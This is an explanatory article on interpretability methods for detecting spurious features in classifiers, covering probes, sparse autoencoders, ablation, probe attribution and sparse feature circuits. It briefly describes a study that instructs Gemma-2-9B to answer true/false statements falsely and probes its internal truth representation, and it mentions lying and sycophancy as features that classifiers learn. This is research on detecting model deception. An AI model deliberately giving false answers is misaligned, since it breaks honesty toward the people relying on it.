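# Methods for finding spurious features behind model predictions and how they are evaluated

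## What a spurious feature is and what it means for a model to rely on one

A classifier learns from labelled examples, but ordinary training doesn't specify which property of the examples the labels are about. Suppose the task is to read a short biography and decide whether its subject is a professor or a nurse, and in the training data every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier that has only learned to distinguish men from women will score perfectly on that data, but it will label female professors as nurses. Profession is the *intended feature*, the property of the input that the classifier is supposed to use. Gender is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the label in the training data, but the people who set the task did not mean to measure it.

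The same thing happens outside occupation data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of natural language inference, where a model has to say whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In a widely used training set for that task, words like "never" appear so often in contradictions that a model can classify many examples correctly by looking for negation. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) studied skin-lesion photographs in which coloured calibration patches appear in nearly half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. A small image network trained on those photographs classified 84% of test images correctly on average, but only 37% of malignant lesions after the researchers pasted a patch into the picture.

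Le and colleagues define a spurious feature as one that is statistically informative about the label but not causally related to it. For the biographies, intention matters more than causation. When gender and profession always agree, both predict the label equally well, so no statistic over the training data can identify which one is spurious. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) argue that an unintended signal is a problem simply because it is unintended, however well it predicts the label. Someone therefore has to decide what the task is. If the task were to predict gender, gender would be the intended feature.

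The biographies come from *Bias in Bios*, a dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built to study gender bias in automated hiring. They searched web archives from 2014 to 2018 for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and collected 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations. The classifier gets only the text after that first sentence, because the first sentence states the occupation. The gender labels are based on the pronouns in the text and are therefore binary. The researchers acknowledge that this simplification leaves out people who do not fit it.

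### The ambiguous set, the balanced set and the four groups

Marks and colleagues kept only the professors and nurses in the dataset and drew two sets from them. The *ambiguous set* contains only male professors and female nurses, so the labels fit "profession" and "gender" equally well. The *balanced set* contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They trained the classifier on the ambiguous set and tested it on the balanced set, where gender doesn't predict profession.

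Each combination of profession and gender is a *group*. The table below uses invented numbers to show how often a classifier names the right profession for each group.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 90% | 40% |
| Nurses | 20% | 90% |

Profession accuracy on the balanced set is the average of the four cells, 60%. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest cell, the 20% for male nurses. Gender accuracy scores the same outputs as guesses about gender, counting "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". The scores for male professors and female nurses stay the same. For female professors and male nurses, each wrong answer about profession becomes a correct guess about gender, and vice versa, so 40% becomes 60% and 20% becomes 80%. The average gender accuracy is therefore 80%. A classifier whose answers did not vary with gender would have a gender accuracy of 50%.

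The real classifier's results were similar to the invented one's. Marks and colleagues report accuracies of 61.9% for profession, 87.4% for gender and 24.4% for the worst group. Since the four groups are of equal size, these figures imply that the classifier predicted profession correctly about 99% of the time on the two groups it had seen in training, and about a quarter of the time on each of the two it had not.

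Worst-group accuracy is useful because an ordinary test set has the same skew as the training data, so the groups on which a model fails barely affect its average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues showed this with Waterbirds, a dataset of photographed birds pasted onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network fitted every group in the training data almost perfectly, apparently by memorising the exceptions, but its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

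Reliance also comes in degrees. Le and colleagues retrained an image network on versions of Waterbirds with fewer and fewer birds on the "wrong" background. When a quarter of each class stood on the wrong background, the network recognised 95% of landbirds on water and 74% of waterbirds on land. When none did, which makes the training data an ambiguous set, those figures fell to 34% and 22%. A network that used only the background would have scored zero on both, so this one still made some use of the intended feature, perhaps because it started from weights pretrained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. The biography classifier's 24.4% on its worst group likewise suggests that it did not rely on the spurious feature alone.

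### Correlated, encoded, used

"The model relies on gender" can mean three things that people often confuse. Gender may *correlate* with the label in the data. The model may *encode* gender, meaning that one can read gender from its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes between input and output. Or the model may *use* gender, meaning that its prediction depends on gender.

Counting examples is enough to find a correlation in a dataset, without using a model. In the test portion of Bias in Bios, 14.6% of the surgeons are women, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found a gender imbalance, toward men or women, in almost every occupation. A correlation like this gives a model the opportunity to learn a spurious feature, but it doesn't show that the model has learned one.

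For encoding, the standard tool is the *linear probe*, a linear classifier that someone trains on a model's activations to predict a chosen property:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $W$ and $b$ are the weights and bias that the probe learns, and $g$ turns the resulting scores into a prediction. If a probe trained on gender labels does clearly better than chance on new biographies, the activations encode gender in a form that a weighted sum can detect. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends training the same probe on randomly assigned labels as a control. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy reflects what the probe can memorise more than what the activations contain.

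Keeping gender out of the activations by editing the text is hard. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles from the biographies, then trained classifiers to predict gender from what remained, using data balanced so that occupation did not help. A simple word-count model was 65.5% accurate and a recurrent network 68.2%, against 50% for guessing. The remaining text still contained words such as "husband" and "mother", and they concluded that deleting every word that correlates with gender was not feasible.

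To show that a model uses a feature, one has to change the feature and see whether the prediction changes. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped "he" for "she", "his" for "her" and so on, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the word-count model, 12.2% with a model based on averaged word vectors and 4.6% with the recurrent network. They note that the swap shows what the classifier would predict if the same text had used the other pronouns, not what it would predict if the subject had been of the other gender and the rest of the biography had differed accordingly.

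Testing on a balanced set, where gender and profession are independent, also gives evidence of use, since outputs that still track gender must depend on gender or on something correlated with it. Equal accuracy across groups is weaker evidence that a model does not use gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues noticed that their recurrent network put attention weight on the word "women" even for occupations where it performed equally well for both genders, and inferred that a model can use gender without producing a gap. This is possible, but it may not be true of their network, because attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance, according to Barez and colleagues.

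High probe accuracy is evidence that a model encodes a feature, but not that the model relies on it. In the biography experiment, the classifier of Marks and colleagues is a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose weights stay frozen. They average the activations near the end of that model over all words of the biography and train only the linear layer. For comparison, they trained another linear layer, which they call the oracle, on the same kind of activations with profession labels from the balanced set. The oracle scored 93.0% on profession, 91.9% on the worst group and 49.4% on gender. Both features were therefore readable from the activations. The original classifier mostly used gender and the oracle used profession, but a gender probe trained on the shared activations would have had the same accuracy in both cases.

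Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, had shown something similar for models trained from start to finish on a task. They took a natural language inference dataset and kept only the sentence pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. They trained several sentence encoders on these pairs and others on an ordinary sample of the same size, then probed all of them for tense. Probe accuracy was 78 to 83% for the encoders trained on past-tense pairs and 80 to 83% for the others, while chance was 50%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the encoders started from random vectors instead, accuracy dropped to between 60 and 63%. Few people now use small models like these, but a large pretrained language model brings far more information to a task than word vectors do,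 so there is little reason to expect the problem to have shrunk.

The word "probe" can refer to two things here. The biography classifier is itself a linear probe, trained on profession labels, and its output is the prediction under study. There may also be a separate probe trained to detect gender, but whatever changes that probe's output does not necessarily change the predicted profession.

### Sparse autoencoders and ablation

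Swapping pronouns works when researchers already suspect that a model relies on gender and know which words indicate it. Without such a suspicion, they can look for spurious features in the model's activations, but they need a way to divide those activations into parts. Single neurons are often a poor choice. In the last layer of their skin-lesion network, Le and colleagues found that some neurons responded mainly to the calibration patch, some mainly to the lesion, and others shifted between the two from image to image. Removing one of these mixed neurons also removes part of the intended feature.

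A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) offers a finer division. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h = \sum_i f_i(h)\, v_i + b_{\text{SAE}} + \varepsilon(h)$$

Each unit $i$ of the dictionary is a *latent*. It has a fixed direction $v_i$ and, for any given input, an activation $f_i(h)$, which is zero for most latents most of the time. The bias $b_{\text{SAE}}$ is the same for every input, and $\varepsilon(h)$ is the error, whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. Training penalises both a large error and large latent activations, and the penalty on activations is what keeps the sum short. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M have 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. In the model's main stream of activations between 54 and 108 of them are active at once on average, depending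 on the layer. The error accounts for 1 to 15% of the variance, which is not negligible. (A transcoder is a related dictionary that learns to reproduce what a layer computes.)

Papers in this area usually call latents "features", but a feature such as gender is a property of the biography, while a latent is something that an SAE happened to learn. A latent may track gender, track one pronoun, or match nothing that a person would name.

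*Ablation* tests whether a latent matters. In the simplest version one sets it to zero by subtracting its contribution from the activation, and lets the rest of the model run on from there. For a set $S$ of latents:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(h)\, v_i$$

A common variant sets each latent to its average value instead. Both methods leave the error term unchanged, so ablating every gender latent does not remove the gender information that the SAE did not capture.

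Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used this operation to compare what a probe reads with what a model uses. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. A linear probe for truth read the model's activations at layer 20. They ranked the 16,384 latents of an SAE at that layer first by how closely each latent's direction aligned with the probe's weights, then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each latent. Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating latents that ranked high in both flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on the number ablated. Ablating equally many latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6% of answers, and ablating random latents flipped 1%.

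The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips do not look like general damage. The size of the difference is less certain. Over five repetitions with resampled data, the average flip rates were 10.5% for the shared latents and 5.9% for the probe-only ones, and on held-out statements they were 12.2% and 8.5%. The shared latents had the higher rate throughout, but even the probe-only latents flipped several times as many answers as random ones. Alignment with a probe is therefore evidence, though rather weak, that a model uses a latent.

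A null result is harder to interpret than a positive one. Barez and colleagues point out that an unchanged prediction after some information is removed does not prove that the model ignored that information, because the model may also store it elsewhere or reach the answer another way. When the result is positive, ablation can show that a latent affects the prediction, but not that the latent represents gender. Checking that requires looking at the texts that activate it.

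### Finding a spurious feature and removing a known one

Once gender is known to be the spurious feature and gender labels are available, there are many ways to remove it. Sagawa and colleagues train the network to do well on the group it currently performs worst on, which requires knowing the group of every training example. With early stopping to prevent memorisation, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 86.0%. Another method is to train a probe for gender and delete the direction it finds from the network's activations. Marks and colleagues observe that nearly all earlier work needs labelled data in which the spurious feature predicts the label less well than the intended one. An ambiguous set has no such data. It contains no male nurses, for example, so a training procedure can't give more weight to the model's errors on them.

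Finding a spurious feature is a different problem from removing one that has already been named, such as gender. The researcher has a classifier, its training data and perhaps an SAE, and wants to learn what the classifier responds to, including things nobody thought of beforehand. Marks and colleagues propose one such procedure, SHIFT, in which a person inspects the latents behind the classifier's output and ablates those that seem irrelevant to the task. A finding method succeeds if the spurious feature appears among a manageable number of candidates and a person can recognise it there. Removal is judged by whether the predictions stop depending on the feature while accuracy on the intended one holds up.

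Most experiments on finding spurious features have to simulate not knowing what the feature is. The researchers choose a feature in advance, such as gender, build an ambiguous set around it, and check whether the method finds it. Marks and colleagues gave SHIFT only the labels from the ambiguous set, and kept the balanced set for scoring and for the classifiers they compared with SHIFT. However, the person judging the latents knew that the dataset came with gender labels.

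## Ranking a model's internal units by their effect on a probe

In SHIFT, a person inspects the latents behind a classifier's output, but an SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many to read through. *Probe attribution* scores each latent by how much it moves the output of a linear probe, so that the person can start with the highest scores. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) sets out the formula that later benchmarks have kept, and applies it to two language models, Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B.

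### The attribution score

The researchers first train a probe on labelled texts, for example to separate nurses from professors in the ambiguous set. They run the texts through the language model, pass the activations to an SAE and record how strongly each latent fires. Then they score each latent $i$:

$$I_i = (v_i \cdot w)\,(\mu_i^{+} - \mu_i^{-})$$

Here $v_i$ is the latent's direction, $w$ is the probe's weight vector, and $\mu_i^{+}$ and $\mu_i^{-}$ are the latent's average activations on positive inputs (say, nurses) and negative inputs (professors). They then sort the latents by score and keep the top $N$.

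The first factor measures how much the probe's output changes when the latent's activation rises by one unit. It is zero if the probe is insensitive to the latent's direction. The second factor, a difference of means, measures how much more the latent fires on one class than on the other. A latent that fires equally on both may change the probe's output a lot, but the change is the same for the average nurse as for the average professor. Such a latent doesn't help tell them apart, and its score is close to zero.

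The numbers below are invented.

| Latent | $v_i \cdot w$ | Mean on nurses | Mean on professors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession (hospital words) | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.20 |
| Common (full stops) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 |
| Female pronouns | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68 |

The pronoun latent ranks first, and the common latent ranks last even though its direction best matches the probe. The score is not enough to determine whether the pronoun latent is spurious, because that depends on the task.

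Leaving out the activations makes a practical difference. Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents by direction alone, and also trained a mask that uses both direction and activation to reproduce the truth probe's output from as few latents as possible. Ablating 16 latents chosen by the mask flipped 17.6% of the model's answers, while ablating the 16 with the best-matching directions flipped 6.1%. The mask does not compare class means, so this result does not test the formula above.

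The same formula works for latents that fire more on professors. For example, a latent for "he" might have a first factor of −0.5 and means of 0.1 on nurses and 2.1 on professors, which gives −0.5 × (0.1 − 2.1) = 1.00. The score is negative only when a latent pushes the probe toward the class on which it fires less. When debiasing a classifier, Karvonen and colleagues rank latents by the absolute value of the score, so they also keep latents with strongly negative scores.

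When the probe and the SAE sit at the same layer, the score is exact. Replacing the activation $h$ in the probe's output $w \cdot h + b$ with the SAE's sum gives

$$w \cdot h + b = \sum_i f_i(h)\,(v_i \cdot w) + w \cdot \varepsilon(h) + \text{constant}$$

Averaging this over the nurses, averaging it over the professors and subtracting one from the other removes the constant:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_i I_i + w \cdot (\bar{\varepsilon}^{+} - \bar{\varepsilon}^{-})$$

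The gap is the difference between the probe's average output on nurses and on professors, and each latent's score is its share of that gap. If the three invented latents were the only ones and the SAE had no error, the gap would be 3.03, and ablating the pronoun latent would reduce it to 1.35. A smaller gap does not always change predictions, because a biography changes class only if the probe's output for that biography crosses the threshold.

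A latent's score also depends on the texts used for the averages. On a balanced set, half of the nurses and half of the professors are women, so a pronoun latent fires about equally on both professions and scores near zero, even if the probe depends on it heavily. It scores high only on data where gender and profession are correlated.

### Choosing latents with and without the spurious label

Karvonen and colleagues describe two ways to use the scores to choose which latents to ablate. In one, which follows SHIFT, they rank the latents by attribution to the biased probe, the one trained on the ambiguous set, and a judge then picks out the high-scoring latents that are unrelated to the task. They used a language model as the judge, whereas Marks and colleagues had used a person. This method needs no gender labels, and a researcher could use it without already suspecting that the probe relied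 on gender.

The other method uses a second probe, trained to predict gender, instead of a judge. It ranks the latents by attribution to that probe and ablates the top $N$ from the biased probe's input. Training the second probe requires gender labels on texts in which gender and profession do not match, because on the ambiguous set both probes would have identical labels and learn the same thing. Anyone who has such texts with profession labels could train a better classifier on them instead. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this method corresponds to what Marks and colleagues call a skyline, a comparison that uses information the tested method lacks.

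The second method also changes what the score measures. A latent for the word "husband" could rank high because it strongly affects the gender probe, even if it barely affects the biased one.

*SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, adopted the second method to avoid the cost and possible biases of a language-model judge. It reports that both people and a language model found the selected latents interpretable and well matched to the target concept. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) also selects latents with a probe for the spurious label. Selecting latents this way is reasonable for comparing SAEs, where the question is whether an SAE isolates gender. The results are weaker evidence about finding spurious features, because the researcher specifies in advance which feature to look for.

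Neither method determines how many latents to keep. Karvonen and colleagues raised $N$ until they saw statistically significant differences between SAEs, and found that larger models needed a larger $N$. They call the best choice of $N$ an open problem.

### Which feature the probe learns

A gender latent can rank high for the biased probe only if that probe learned to use gender. Karvonen and colleagues found that how much a probe relies on gender depends on the language model. They trained probes on male professors and female nurses and tested them on balanced data. The Pythia-70M probe was 77% accurate on gender and 72% on profession, whereas the Gemma-2-2B probe was 64% accurate on gender and 86% on profession.

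Training the Gemma-2-2B probe with a large batch size reduced its gender accuracy to below 55%, while a smaller batch size gave a more even mixture of gender and profession. Because the probes still relied more on profession, Karvonen and colleagues reversed the roles for that model, ablating profession latents to improve gender classification.

Experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, suggest a way to predict which of two correlated features a classifier will learn. The researchers defined 37 features with two values each, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and accurate or lying. Language models wrote passages that combined two features at a time. For each of 663 pairs, they trained classifiers on passages in which the two features always agreed, then tested them on passages in which the features conflicted. For example, a classifier trained on Spanish code and English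 prose learned to distinguish Spanish from English rather than code from prose.

They then fitted a *feature strength* to each feature, a number that works much like a chess rating. The difference between two strengths predicts how strongly a classifier will favor one feature over the other. When they left out one pair at a time and predicted it from the rest, they correctly predicted which feature the classifier would favor for 96.5% of pairs with linear probes and 92.4% with fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights of the whole language model.

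For probes there is a simple explanation. Suppose that feature A shifts a passage's average activation by $+a$ or $-a$ from some midpoint $c$, and feature B shifts it by $+b$ or $-b$. The two training classes then have means $c + a + b$ and $c - a - b$. A strongly regularised probe points roughly along the difference between them, which is the direction $a + b$. Now take a conflicting passage at $c + a - b$. Measured from the midpoint, its score is

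$$(a + b) \cdot (a - b) = \lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert b \rVert^2$$

If $a$ is longer than $b$, the score is positive and the probe follows feature A. A probe therefore tends to learn whichever feature moves the activations more, whether or not it is the intended one. This holds only approximately, because real activations are not exact sums of this kind.

Fine-tuned classifiers did not follow this rule as closely. Feature strengths in the classifiers had a rank correlation of 0.63 with those in the probes, and the classifiers responded far more to short planted strings than the shift in activations would suggest. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned classifier toward it but barely moved a probe. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features for both. Attribution to a probe may therefore not reveal what a fine-tuned model has learned from the same data,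 since the two may rely on different features.

These results call for some caution because language models wrote nearly all the test passages, an automated research system did much of the work, and the researchers gave their overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The probe rankings were almost unchanged in four other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which seems to conflict with the difference between Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. But Pythia-70M is much smaller than those four models, and the effect of batch size suggests that training settings explain some of the difference.

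### When the SAE and the probe sit at different layers

The dot product in the score only makes sense if the latent and the probe share a layer. If the SAE is at an earlier layer, the layers in between transform the latent's contribution before it reaches the probe, so a direction that matches $w$ at layer 2 could have almost any effect on a probe at layer 5. In this case, Karvonen and colleagues estimate the effect with a gradient, which essentially replaces $w$ in the formula. This requires extra forward and backward passes for every class and every batch of texts, whereas the same-layer score needs only stored activations. An SAE after the probe's layer is no use because its latents cannot influence the probe.

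The same difficulty arises when researchers want to explain the language model's own output instead of a probe's. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that correlations, class means and probe weights do not in general determine an intervention's effect. A sample of ordinary texts shows how the output varies only along the directions in which activations vary across those texts, but an ablation can move the activation in a different direction. A linear probe's weights give its response to any change in the activation, but finding the response of the rest of the language model requires the gradient or the intervention itself.

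They tested this on four pairings of a model with an SAE, using GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Among ablations of single latents that had any effect, gradients correctly predicted whether the model's answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97% of cases. A linear fit between latent activation and model output was right in only 17 to 35%. This is worse than a coin toss, probably in part because the fit used only the last position of the prompt and so predicted no change for latents that fired only on earlier words.

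Guo and colleagues illustrate the gap with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B completes with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Ablating the latent ranked first by a statistical measure of importance hardly changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

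### Split and merged features

Even at a shared layer, where the score is exact, it applies to individual latents, and a feature may be split across several of them. Suppose a larger SAE replaced the female-pronoun latent in the table with four latents for different pronouns, each with a quarter of its score. Each would score 0.42, and the profession latent, at 1.20, would now rank first. The probe would depend on gender as much as before, but someone who read only the top of the list might miss it. Adding the four scores would solve the problem if one knew which latents belonged together.

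Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, may have encountered this. They trained eight SAEs on Pythia-70M that differed only in their random starting weights, and pooled the latents. Ablating the 20 latents in the pool with the highest attribution to a gender probe removed less bias than ablating the top 20 of a single SAE with the same total number of latents. They suggest that the pool held more than 20 similar gender latents, so the rest still carried the signal. Redundancy may not be the whole explanation, because the pool still did worse when they ablated more latents. The differences were also small, since none of the SAEs recovered more than about 7% of the accuracy the probe had lost to the bias.

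A latent can also fail to fire on some examples of what it seems to track, because more specific latents cover them. This is called *feature absorption*, and it gets worse as SAEs get wider. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent that seems to track US cities but doesn't fire on New York or Detroit, which each have their own latent. In probe attribution, absorption lowers the general latent's mean activation and therefore its score.

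Narrow SAEs have the opposite problem, which Chanin and colleagues call *feature hedging*. An SAE with too few latents to represent two correlated features separately tends to mix some of one into the latent for the other. They showed this by training an SAE with a single latent on artificial activations containing two orthogonal features. The latent learned only the more common feature when the two occurred independently. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent learned a blend containing about a quarter as much of the second as of the first.

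The latent blends the two features because this reduces the reconstruction error. In one of their cases, 30% of inputs contain only the first feature and 10% contain both. If each feature has length 1 and the latent points exactly along the first, the SAE misses the second feature in 10% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees toward the second feature reduces the error to 0.07, because the SAE then reconstructs the inputs with both features much better and the more common inputs only slightly worse.

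A stronger penalty on latent activations removed the blend when the two features were only loosely correlated, but not when one always occurred with the other. It also didn't help when the features tended not to occur together, in which case the latent contained a negative amount of the second feature.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to existing SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old latents shifted along the directions of the new ones. Old latents without hedging should not have shifted. They tested SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Hedging was by far the worst in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained at every size.

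For the biographies, whether the SAE separates gender from profession depends on how the two correlate in its training text, not in the ambiguous set. If most nurses mentioned in that text are women, a narrow SAE may learn a latent that combines the two. That latent would score high for the biased probe, and a judge would have to either ablate it and lose part of the intended feature or keep it and leave part of the bias in place.

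### Unstable selections and the SAE's error

Some researchers select units as part of training the probe. They give the probe all of a model's units as inputs and add an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of the probe's weights and drives most of them to zero. The units with nonzero weights are the candidates. However, when several units carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one, more or less arbitrarily, and discard the others.

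Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked a method of this kind that looks for ordinary neurons, rather than SAE latents, linked to false answers. Out of 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the penalised probe selected between 4 and 10 on each of three question-answering datasets, 22 in total. On trivia questions, such a probe distinguished reliably correct from reliably wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

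The probe's selection of neurons was much less certain than its predictions. Of the 22 neurons it selected, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron it left out. Cavus and colleagues also repeated the selection on five resamples of the training data. On average, two runs shared 45 to 69% of the neurons that either had selected, depending on the dataset. They then trained probes with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over correlated units, and took the same number of top neurons. These included at most a quarter of the original selection. The percentages are rough because so few neurons were selected, but a unit's absence from a sparse selection is clearly weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

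Probe attribution avoids this problem if its probe has no L1 penalty, because it then scores every latent. It still depends on one SAE, and another training run may produce different latents. Gadgil and colleagues trained a large SAE on Gemma-2-2B five times and searched for each latent's closest match in the other runs. The best matches had an average cosine similarity of only 0.27, where 1 would mean an identical direction. Repeating the ranking with a retrained SAE of this kind would therefore probably change many of its entries, even if the probe and the texts stayed the same.

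The ranking also leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, the reconstructed activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals and a normalised squared error of 0.21, so around a fifth of the signal was missing. If part of that missing signal carries information about gender, the probe can use it, but no latent's score will reflect it. Giving the probe the SAE's reconstruction as its input, as Karvonen and colleagues do, removes this error from the calculation, but the scores then explain a classifier that receives less information than the original did. For a probe that reads the full activation, the equation for the gap gives the error's contribution, which is the gap minus the sum of all the latents' scores. If that contribution is large, the probe may be using a feature that is missing from the ranking.

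## Tracing a prediction through a feature circuit

Probe attribution ranks the latents of one SAE at one layer, but it doesn't show what made those latents fire. A late-layer latent that pushes a classifier toward "nurse" may fire because earlier layers detected words about hospitals or the pronoun "she". Marks and colleagues score latents in every layer and estimate how strongly each one affects those in later layers. They call the result a *sparse feature circuit*, a graph of the latents with the largest effects on a chosen output and the connections between them.

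### The model as a graph

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer of a transformer, the standard design for such models, an attention block moves information between tokens and an MLP transforms the activation at each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, which carries activations through all the layers. Marks and colleagues put SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each of Pythia-70M's six layers, and one more on the word embeddings at the start, for a total of 19.

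At every token, each latent is a node in the graph, and each SAE's whole error vector is a single *error node*. Since the latents and the error add up to the original activation, inserting the SAEs doesn't change the model's output.

When computing gradients in this graph, Marks and colleagues hold the error fixed while they vary the latents. The error is the activation minus the SAE's reconstruction, so if a program recomputed it whenever a latent changed, the change in the error would cancel the change in the reconstruction, and every latent would seem to have no effect.

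### The indirect effect and two ways to estimate it

A node's score is its *indirect effect* on a metric $m$, which is some number computed from the model's output. Take the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let $m$ be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node $a$ is

$$\text{IE}(m; a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

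Here $x_{\text{clean}}$ is "The teacher" and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the node's value on "The teachers". The "do" means running the model on "The teacher", setting this node to $a_{\text{patch}}$, and letting the rest of the computation proceed. If $m$ is −3 on "The teacher" and rises to −1 when one latent is set to its plural value, that latent has an indirect effect of 2. A biography has no natural second input to supply $a_{\text{patch}}$, so for classifiers Marks and colleagues set the node to zero instead.

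Measuring this exactly is called activation patching, and it requires a separate run of the model for every node. By the averages Marks and colleagues report for their SAEs, about 1,900 latents are active at each token in Pythia-70M. Ablating them one at a time in an 80-token biography would take around 150,000 runs, even though Pythia-70M is tiny. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter model.

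Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a much cheaper estimate, which treats the model as linear around the clean input:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

The gradient gives the change in $m$ per unit of change in the node, and the bracket is how much the node changes. *Attribution patching* needs two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass, which yields the gradients for all nodes at once. Nanda puts the total computation at about four forward passes, however many nodes there are.

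The estimate is exact for a linear probe at the SAE's own layer, as in probe attribution. It is approximate for a latent further from the output, because the gradient gives only a linear approximation of the nonlinear layers in between.

*Integrated gradients* reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values of the node:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

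Marks and colleagues use ten points, with $\alpha$ = 0, 0.1, and so on up to 0.9.

A small example shows the difference. Let $m = \text{ReLU}(a - 1)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose we change $a$ from 3 to 0.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | ReLU(−1) − ReLU(2) | −2 |
| Attribution patching | gradient 1 at $a$ = 3, times −3 | −3 |
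| Integrated gradients | average gradient 0.6, times −3 | −1.8 |

The metric stops falling once $a$ drops below 1, but attribution patching applies the gradient at 3, which is 1, to the whole drop from 3 to 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over ten points: 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The gradient is 0 at the first four and 1 at the other six, so the average is 0.6. With more points, the estimated effect approaches −2.

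The published formula divides by $N$, but an earlier version of the paper omitted this division, which would give −18 here. Without it, every score would be ten times too large. The order of the nodes would stay the same, but a fixed cut-off would let far more of them into the circuit.

Integrated gradients takes more compute than attribution patching because it needs a new gradient at each of the ten points and can't treat all nodes together. Moving an early node partway toward its new value also changes the later nodes that depend on it. Nodes that don't depend on one another, such as the latents of one SAE at one token, can share a run. With 19 SAEs and ten points, integrated gradients needs as many as 190 forward and backward passes, where attribution patching needs one backward pass. This is practical for Pythia-70M but can be impractical for larger models. In *When Attribution Patching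 Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more, though they ran the method separately for each attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention block.

### Choosing nodes and connecting them

Marks and colleagues average over examples to get one score per node for a whole dataset. If all sentences follow a template, so that the third token always starts a relative clause, they keep positions separate and treat the same latent at two positions as two nodes. For biographies, which follow no template, they first add up a latent's effects over all tokens in a text. A latent for "she" with an effect of 0.02 at each of eight pronouns then scores 0.16 for that text.

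The feature circuit includes every node whose average effect has an absolute value above a threshold. For the Pythia-70M biography classifier, the threshold was 0.1, and 67 latents passed it.

The next step is to score edges. An edge runs from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $d$, and its weight is the effect on $m$ of changing $u$ when the change can reach $d$ directly but not by way of any other node. The estimate multiplies two gradients:

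$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_u d\,\big|_{\text{others fixed}} \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

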